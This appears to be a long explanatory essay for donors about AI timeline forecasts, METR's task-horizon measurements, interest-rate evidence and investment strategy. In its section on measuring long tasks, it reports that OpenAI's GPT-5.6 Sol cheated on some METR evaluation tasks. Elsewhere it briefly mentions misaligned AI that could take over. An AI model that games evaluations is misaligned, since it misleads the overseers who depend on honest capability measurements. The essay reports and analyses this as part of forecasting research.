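| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
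| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |

METR's horizon is missing from the table because it is a measurement, and turning it into a date takes further assumptions.

### From task length to a date

A forecaster who extends METR's trend needs the current horizon, the doubling time, and the horizon AI must reach before the event happens. The wait is then

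months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the current horizon is 40 hours, or one working week, and the event requires AI that can complete a project lasting a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow fiftyfold, which takes about 5.6 doublings. Counting from METR's November update, it would reach 2,000 hours in October 2028 if it doubles every four months, or in March 2030 if it doubles every seven months, METR's original figure.

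| Horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | November 2029 | February 2032 |

The change in doubling time moves the date by about six months if a month-long horizon is enough, and by more than two years if AI needs a ten-year horizon. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough.

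The length of task AI can handle also depends on the required success rate. In May the institute's panel learned that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR put the same model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, at least five times as long. Someone who needs AI to succeed 80% of the time therefore has to wait another two or three doublings for the same horizon, or at least nine months at the four-month pace.

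METR says a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours, so an employee who knows the project might be much faster. A model's success also varies among tasks of similar length, so its horizon is not a strict cutoff. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

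For these reasons, the AI Futures Project now gives more weight to a trend in "coding uplift", or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The simplest version of this trend assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the arrival of an automated coder in May 2028.

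Current uplift is hard to measure, however. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting from that figure and changing nothing else delays the automated coder by two years, to spring 2030.

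### Measuring the longest tasks

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to task length, then finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Once a model can do most of the tasks, only a few long ones show where its performance falls off, so each has a large effect on the estimate. In May 2026 METR warned on its tracker that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

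METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the next month shows how unreliable these measurements can be. The model cheated on some tasks. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it followed its usual rule of counting cheating as failure, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed the only data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the treatment of cheating alone could move a forecast by a year and a half.

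The November update was partly a response to this problem. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, so the 16-hour warning about the old set does not directly apply to the new horizon of a working week. But a horizon based on estimated human times is less reliable than one based on measured times.

METR also found that the trend on checkable tasks did not extend to work requiring judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answers, but this is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes months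 to confirm, as it does for a choice of research direction.

The technology writer Ramez Naam takes this further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own employees use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can complete in practice are far shorter than the forecasts imply. Between June and October 2026, he writes, the length of the tasks AI could complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or AI 2027, the scenario Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, would imply. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the dates in the table above without adjustment, because a slower growth rate would widen the gap every year, whereas a constant gap would only delay arrival by a fixed number of months. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, though.

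### Why the dates are decades apart

Definitions account for a good part of the disagreement. The AI Impacts survey is the clearest case because it asked about nearly the same thing in two ways. Researchers asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave 2047, while those asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation* gave 2116. It is hard to see how any occupation could remain impossible to automate for 69 years after machines could do every task, so many respondents must have been reacting to the wording. Donors should be careful not to read too much into either date.

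The automated coder and the institute's AGI differ more in substance. A company could prefer AI to all its programmers well before AI outperforms a leading lawyer, nurse-educator and accountant. The institute's date also includes the time it takes to recognize AGI, because the institute asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

Forecasters attach different conditions as well. The institute's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert puts 80% on that, and a 25% chance by 2039 if it does, so the unconditional chance by 2039 is about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. The chance by 2050 is about 40%. To reach an unconditional 50%, the conditional probability has to be 62.5%, which falls roughly midway between the expert's median of 2050 and upper quartile of 2065. That puts the unconditional median around 2057. (The institute reports medians for each question separately, so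 multiplying them is only approximate.)

The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, for example. This assumption makes its dates earlier. Its forecasters admit that they had not previously thought much about whether their forecasts allowed for such delays, and that their published notes implied an adjustment some of them were not making. A donor who expects regulation or voluntary pauses would therefore need to add time to Kokotajlo's median to get an arrival date.

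The remaining disagreement is largely about whether AI will speed up AI research. Suppose AGI needs ten more years of progress at the old pace. If AI assistance doubles the pace and then has no further effect, AGI arrives in five years. If the pace is twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, AGI arrives in two and a half years. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on this dispute with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters.

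METR has since obtained some direct evidence by examining internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

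In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the finding moved many people towards shorter timelines and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The finding is probably the best evidence so far that AI assistance matters at the scale of a whole company. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The measure of progress also covers tasks that are easy to verify, which are the tasks on which METR's horizons look strongest. A twofold speed-up is compatible with either hypothetical case, because it doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising.

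### How earlier forecasts did

The best test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, outcomes were available for 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned tests of AI: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects; QuALITY, which tests reading of long passages; and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

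| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected less AI progress than happened, and the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts. Both were much too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that even the median beat that rule.

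That result gives some support to people who extend METR's curve, but it does not validate their dates, because the tournament questions covered about three years and many concerned things that change slowly or rarely happen. Accuracy in the tournament also had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so a donor cannot simply adopt the long-term views of the forecasters with the best short-term record.

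The Forecasting Research Institute found the same kind of error in its newer panel. Late in 2025, it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader pointed out that 33% meant solving five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The experts were still wrong, but the result was less surprising than the percentages suggest.

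The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% horizon are more informative. In spring 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the experts' median forecasts imply that the doubling time would lengthen from about seven months to roughly three years after 2026. It seems likely that many of them gave a year that felt reasonable without working out what it implied about the trend, though they may have had reasons to expect such an abrupt slowdown.

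People with short timelines have been wrong in the other direction. AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so neither thought it more likely than not that events would happen that quickly.

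In August 2026 the authors estimated that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the speed predicted in AI 2027. AI 2027 predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened. Its largest quantitative error was about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind, although the authors wondered whether they had chosen a poor survey to measure this. Its predictions about the automation of coding and the gap between the leading American and Chinese models were more accurate.

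The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on which measures they include and how they average them. They dropped some expired predictions from the latest comparison, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. Mowshowitz considers the twofold speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam thinks OpenAI's internal data show real work falling further behind it. They can both be right, because one is looking at progress on tests and the other at employees' tasks. Still, progress up to late 2026 has been roughly three-quarters as fast as the scenario predicted, which makes it more accurate than most forecasts from 2022.

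On Metaculus, the average predicted wait for general AI fell from about fifty years to well under ten during the first half of the decade. The median date has since moved later, from 2031 when 80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts in early 2025 to October 2032 as of July 2026. The expected wait was about six years at both times, which is what a forecaster with a constant hazard rate would report after a year and a half without AGI. Over almost the same period, METR's horizon rose from under an hour to many hours. The requirement for robotics may partly explain why these benchmark results did not shorten the wait, since an AI system can get much better at programming without getting any better at building a model car.

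### Objections to the evidence

The most detailed attack on AI 2027 came from titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), he examined the code behind the forecast. One of its main versions gave a large share of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the total time for all later doublings has a limit:

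4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one second or one hour. titotal objected that such a model hardly uses the measurement it is supposed to extend, and that there was too little justification for choosing it. He did not offer a better date, but concluded that people should not base major life decisions on such models.

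Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and the group built a new model. He and his colleagues still expect doublings to get faster. They argue that an AI able to match people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point if such AI is possible. This is a reasonable argument for some upward bend, but it gives no reason to prefer 10% to 2%, and at 2% the limit is 200 months. The group now acknowledges that disagreements about the bend can lead to vastly different predictions, which is one reason it turned to coding uplift. Lifland had also allowed for unknown mistakes in the old model. It gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly more demanding than the automated coder, but his own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

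Three ways of calibrating the new model, using time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because all three feed into the same model and the same few people chose the inputs. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing but may have favoured their existing views without noticing. They also say Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift figures.

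The philosopher David Thorstad doubts a premise that most short timelines share. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* he argues that research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and that a process with several essential parts can go only as fast as the slowest. On this view, AI that improves AI would speed up growth for a time and then stall. METR found no major obstacles at Anthropic, which counts against an early stall, but it looked only at the next twelve months and had little confidence in the result. Thorstad has also criticised effective altruists for relying on blog posts and reports that have not been peer reviewed. The defence is that journals are too slow for a subject in which a measurement can be out of date in three months. Public criticism can partly substitute for peer review, as titotal's did, but only if the authors publish enough for someone to check.

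Surveys need checking as well. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel in 2025, it asked what share of panelists would eventually describe progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and presented the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. But a person can be sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" without believing that rapid progress has a 25% chance of happening. titotal also explained this error, and the institute revised its report.

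Forecasters may also be repeating each other. Kokotajlo's own reading of the survey data suggests that coding uplift doubles about every three and a half months. He uses five months because he partly defers to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. He also draws on a private estimate by Greenblatt for the current level of uplift. Kokotajlo is sensible to learn from people he respects, but a donor who then treats his, Lifland's and Greenblatt's forecasts as independent is counting some of the evidence twice. Some forecasters try to prevent this by publishing a figure close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone.

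### Who pays for the forecasts?

Donors who act on short timelines also fund much of the research into them. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives experts' shorter timelines as the first reason for spending faster on AI. It also announces $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than twice what the funder gave Epoch AI in the previous four years. Epoch AI maintains the capabilities index that Kokotajlo's group builds into its model, and produced the measurements Crox used to correct Davidson's. Coefficient Giving is also providing more than $70 million to Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works.

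Nothing here suggests that anyone has altered a result to please a funder. Epoch AI's co-founder Ege Erdil has had some of the longest timelines in the field, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, and many of the organisation's outputs are measurements that others can dispute. Funding is more likely to affect who does the research and which questions they study. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career measuring progress towards it, or to fund that work. Coefficient Giving is also large enough that few researchers on AI timelines can ignore its opinion. A donor can partly correct for this by giving extra weight to sources with different incentives, such as the institute's superforecasters, but their record on AI is worse.

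### How wide should a timeline be?

Toby Ord, the co-founder of Giving What We Can, thinks the argument between short and long timelines is mostly a distraction. He recommends "broad" timelines because well-informed people still disagree after years of discussion, and nobody has a good reason to assume that the other side is mistaken. In an August 2026 interview, he told Wiblin that his median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred, and that he cannot rule it out within nine months. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that at least double the rate of scientific progress.

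Even Kokotajlo is less certain than his reputation suggests. In a forecast of his that Ord discussed earlier in 2026, the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord's approach can be roughly illustrated with numbers. Kokotajlo's distribution gives about a 76% chance of arrival by January 2037, and the institute's median expert gives about a 20% chance of a similarly demanding event by 2039. A donor who weighted the two equally would estimate about a 48% chance by 2039, so the combined median would be around 2040, close to Ord's own. The donor would also estimate about a one-in-seven chance of arrival by January 2029, even if the institute's experts gave that no chance.

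Giving these forecasts exactly equal weight is hard to justify. The experts have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, which is a reason to give them less weight. There is also reason to shift Kokotajlo's dates later, because they assume that nobody slows development down. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of advanced AI. A donor who averages a forecast of automated programming with one of machines that can do every job will get a wide distribution that doesn't correspond to either event.

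## Do financial markets expect transformative AI, and how should a donor invest?

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, while forecasters risk little beyond their reputations, so financial prices are a possible check on AI forecasts. In early 2023, the economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that short timelines should make long-term interest rates high, and that rates were low. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or they were making a mistake that a donor with better forecasts could profit from.

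### Why AI should raise interest rates

A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation, and it rises when people want to save less. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects human extinction has none. The argument therefore applies whether AI brings fast growth or kills everyone. Economists summarise it in the Ramsey rule:

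r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't live to see it. γ measures how much people dislike having plenty in some years and little in others. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, the figure the three use for transformative AI, gives 31%. If γ is 2, the rates are 5% and 61%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise ρ, and therefore the interest rate, by about five percentage points.

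Actual rates were far below this. At the end of 2022 the US government could borrow for 30 years at 1.6% above inflation, and in March of that year the rate had been below zero.

Chow and colleagues also built a model in which transformative AI could arrive in any year. When it arrives, it has a 15% chance of causing human extinction, and otherwise it raises economic growth from 1.8% to 30%.

| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
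|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years. But besides an early median, the bottom two rows assume that the yearly chance of AI stays equally high for all 30 years, so the last row leaves less than a 2% chance that AI fails to arrive in that time. Savings are most useful if AI doesn't arrive, so this possibility largely determines the rate. If p is the chance of no transformative AI within 30 years, the rise in the 30-year rate is at most about −ln(p) ÷ 30. For the last row that is 13.9 points, close to the model's 13.0. A donor who also gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, but a 30% chance of not arriving within 30 years, should expect a rise of no more than about four points.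 Low rates are therefore much weaker evidence against broad timelines like Ord's than against confident short ones.

### The historical evidence

The theory works only if interest rates follow expected growth in practice. Chow and colleagues first compared rates on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following decade or two. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth. Taken literally, this relationship implied growth of 2.6% a year for ten years, given the American rate at the end of 2022. The authors warned that their periods overlapped and that the four economies tend to rise and fall together.

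*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) added professional forecasts from 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates typically rose by about half a point. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and nothing in the data resembles growth of 30% a year.

To study how the risk of extinction would affect saving, researchers had to rely on evidence about individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People seem to invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but these studies can't show how much a shared risk would move interest rates.

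Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. The increase since the end of 2022 is about what the model gives for a move from no chance of transformative AI to a 20% chance by 2043, but the match may be a coincidence. Halperin attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation, and thinks borrowing to build data centres is probably also pushing rates up. He still reads the rate as evidence against explosive growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps twenty, but says an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

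### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out?

One way to separate AI's effect on interest rates from other influences is to look at the days around AI news. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tracked US government bond yields, the returns investors get by buying at the current price, for 30 trading days before and after major AI model releases. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

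Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. To see whether chance could explain this, the economists drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as there were actual releases. After they corrected for having tested many bonds, random dates produced a movement this large about 4% of the time when the window ran 15 days either side of each date, and about 13% of the time when it ran 30 days. A second test with weaker assumptions about the release dates gave 8% and 15%.

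They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later in the surrounding weeks. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where it moved earlier, and yields did not change significantly around the other 13. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, from 2025, used only releases from 2023 and 2024. The 2025 releases alone also show a fall in yields after good news, which makes a fluke less likely, although the single-year estimates are imprecise.

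This is good evidence that investors respond to AI, but yields fell, and under the Ramsey rule they should have risen if a better model meant faster growth or more danger. A simple version of the theory implies that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in expected growth adds up to about 1.5 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

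Yields on safe bonds could fall even if investors expect transformative AI, because the people who buy those bonds may not be the people who will gain from AI. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of this, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his results. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Another possibility is that AI enriches people who already save most of their income and who put some of the gains into bonds. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig also doubt that falling yields mean pessimism about AI. They propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should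 fall around good news about AI, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of that kind.

The effect may also depend on the type of model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) also examined models that anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in the opposite direction after their release. AI's total effect on yields may therefore be smaller than the first study suggests. The bond manager PIMCO, which benefits when people buy bonds, argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI may lower real rates for some years even if it eventually raises growth.

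All this weakens the original argument, because if good news about AI can lower yields, a low rate doesn't show that investors expect AI to come late. Maresca's model allows for much faster growth than today's at almost any likely interest rate. But growth in the model is 11%, not 30%, and the model doesn't refute the case that fear of extinction would raise rates.

### Could investors simply be missing it?

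Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would cut the value of US government bonds by about $1 trillion. They thought professional investors were unlikely to overlook a profit of that size. One reader of their post replied that prices reflect only what traders have thought about, and that almost no traders had considered how likely transformative AI was. Others doubted this, because traders read the same blogs as AI researchers. But even traders who know the argument may be unable to act on it. Another reader wrote that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money, and that anyone who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

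Both sides had examples of how quickly investors notice unusual events. In 1954 the shares of lithium producers rose 461% after the government announced hydrogen bomb tests, although it had not disclosed that the bombs used lithium. In 2020 share prices didn't crash until 20 February, weeks after some effective altruists had begun stocking up for a pandemic. Readers disagreed about this second example, because the crash coincided with the first clear evidence that the virus was spreading in several countries outside China.

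Another problem with betting on doom is that the bet pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. If AI kills everyone without warning, the bet never pays, and if AI makes everyone rich, the winnings hardly matter. Someone who expects either outcome can save less, but one person's spending is too small to move an economy's interest rate. One reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original post, added that nobody pays analysts to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

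Chow and colleagues replied that the bet fails only if AI takes over very suddenly and investors notice nothing beforehand. They also suggested borrowing to give now, which doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 without interest expects to repay only $5. But few donors can borrow on terms like the government's, and the borrower still owes the full amount if the world survives.

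Betting against bonds has not gone badly. The price of a bond fund with an average maturity of about 20 years falls by roughly 20% for each percentage point that interest rates rise, so the increase up to March 2026 would have lowered the price by about a fifth. An investor betting against the fund would have gained from that fall but had to pay the bonds' interest in the meantime, and AI was probably not the main reason for the gain.

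Share prices might seem a more natural place to look, but they are harder to interpret. Shares are worthless after extinction, so hope and fear push their prices in opposite directions. The company that builds transformative AI might not be listed, or a government might take its profits. And faster growth raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, and the Ramsey rule sets the return investors require, then

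price ÷ yearly dividend = 1 ÷ (r − g) = 1 ÷ (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, a share costs 33 times its dividend when growth is 2%, but only about three times when growth is 30%. With γ at 1, growth doesn't change this ratio. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting pattern around model releases in either the American share index or the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. A donor who expects transformative AI can't assume that shares in general will do well.

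### What return could a donor expect?

Many effective altruists think that particular shares will earn high returns. If investors underestimate AI, a donor who is right about timelines can buy shares in the companies that will benefit before their prices rise. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill suggests that philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100. Over ten years, that would be a return of 26% to 58% a year. Whether such returns would justify delaying grants also depends on what the money could achieve later.

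A still higher estimate comes from a commenter on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, a May 2026 post by Michael Dickens about how fast to spend his donor-advised fund (an account of money already given to charity, which the donor can invest and grant later). The commenter thought returns of 50% to 100% a year were reasonable for hedge funds that specialise in AI, based on their past performance. As a rough check, he reasoned that AI and its suppliers make up perhaps 3% of the world's capital and would be most of it after an intelligence explosion, so their owners would gain about thirtyfold in a decade.

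Dickens, who assumes a real return of about 5%, replied that anyone who extrapolates from history should use the long-run return on shares. To expect AI shares to do better, he argued, an investor needs a reason why others, who have seen the same results, have not already bid up the price. Shares that do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and successful funds have tended to fall back to average returns. He acknowledged that AI shares might still be a good investment.

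Dickens is right about the track record. People also hear about the AI funds that did best, which makes past returns look better than the typical investor's were. The thirtyfold calculation doesn't depend on past returns, but it comes to only 41% a year. It also assumes that today's shareholders get all the growth, but companies will pay for many of their new data centres and factories by selling new shares.

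The return a donor should expect from AI shares depends heavily on her own forecast. Suppose AI shares multiply by 30 over ten years if there is an intelligence explosion and lose half their value if there isn't. Ordinary shares growing at 5% a year multiply by 1.6 over the same period, and AI shares match that on average if the chance of an explosion is about 4%. A donor who puts the chance at 20% expects to multiply her money by 6.4 on average, or about 20% a year, even though she sees an 80% chance of losing half of it. She is betting that other investors put the chance of an explosion closer to 4%, or that they demand a large reward for the risk. She also has to choose the right companies, since most early car makers failed even though the car transformed the twentieth century.

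### Having money when it is most useful

A donor might hold AI shares even without expecting them to beat the market. Effective altruists call this mission hedging. The idea is to own investments that do well in the situations where grants are most valuable. The good a donor can expect to do is

average wealth × average good per dollar + covariance of the two

and the covariance is positive if the donor is richer when each dollar does more.

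Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar given to AI safety does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. Ordinary shares turn $1 into $1.50 in both cases, so the donor expects to do 3 units of good. AI shares turn $1 into $2.50 if progress is fast and 50 cents if it is slow. The average is still $1.50, but the donor now expects to do (2.50 × 3 + 0.50 × 1) ÷ 2 = 4 units, a third more than with ordinary shares.

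The result reverses if money is more useful when progress is slow. If we swap the three and the one, AI shares yield 2 units instead of 3. This could easily happen, because fast progress may leave too little time to turn money into research, and a donor may be unable to sell private shares before the critical period. The usefulness of a donation also depends on what other donors can give. If AI companies flourish, Anthropic's founders and staff could have many billions of dollars to give, and another donor's million would add little. If those companies collapse, AI safety groups could lose much of their expected funding just when a donor holding AI shares is also poorer. A small donor may therefore do more good by owning what the large donors don't. The case for mission hedging is stronger for someone who funds work that Anthropic's donors are likely to avoid.

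Some of that work may criticize AI companies, which gives a donor who owns their shares a conflict of interest. A donor with $10 million in one company's shares loses $2 million if a group she funds gets a law passed that lowers the company's value by 20%. She may fund the group anyway, since the hedge was meant to pay for such work, but she has a reason to find its proposals unconvincing. Her grantees may also become more cautious, and their opponents can criticize the source of their funding. Buying existing shares on an exchange gives the company no money directly, while investing in a private funding round helps pay for the development she is worried about.

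Donors can reduce the conflict by owning chip makers or power companies instead of AI laboratories, by disclosing what they own, or by letting someone with no stake choose the grants. Owning chip makers is only a partial solution, because they would also lose money from a law that slowed AI development. Anthropic's founders have less choice for now, because most of what they have promised to give away is stock in the company.

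## How did beliefs about timing make AI a funding priority?

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, after Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He thought that chance was high enough to act on, though he could not share most of the evidence behind his estimate.

### Why 10% was enough

Karnofsky was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He found little evidence in surveys and trends, so he relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers who were also his friends. They and three colleagues listed the kinds of reasoning that AI still lacked, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

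If AI has a 10% chance of arriving in time, work on it is a tenth as valuable as it would be if arrival were certain. That work is still more valuable than work on another cause if AI's stakes are more than ten times as large. Karnofsky judged in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI's stakes exceeded those of any American policy issue he had studied by more than enough to offset this discount. For example, if AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and, if it did, a 5% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction would be 0.5%, or an expected loss of about 37 million of the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016.

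This reasoning can go wrong if the probability is invented. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises so vast a reward that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. Karnofsky had argued against acting on such reasoning, including in the case of AI. He thought his 10% was different because the investigation could have lowered it, for example if his advisers had produced a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems. He also gave lower figures to other technologies, such as a 5% or lower chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years.

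### What each factor added

The problem was large because AI could lead to two kinds of catastrophe. Someone might misuse a very powerful technology that AI had helped develop, or an AI system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers could not stop. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions, but he had found no convincing argument that the problem would be easy to solve. He gave job losses less priority because he expected them to come gradually enough for governments to respond.

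On neglectedness, Karnofsky found that AI research was a large and growing field, but only a few organisations worked on these risks, most of them connected to effective altruism. He knew of no other private funder on the scale of Elon Musk, who had paid for most of one grant programme and was turning his attention to OpenAI. Karnofsky admitted that the AI laboratories might eventually cover all the useful work themselves.

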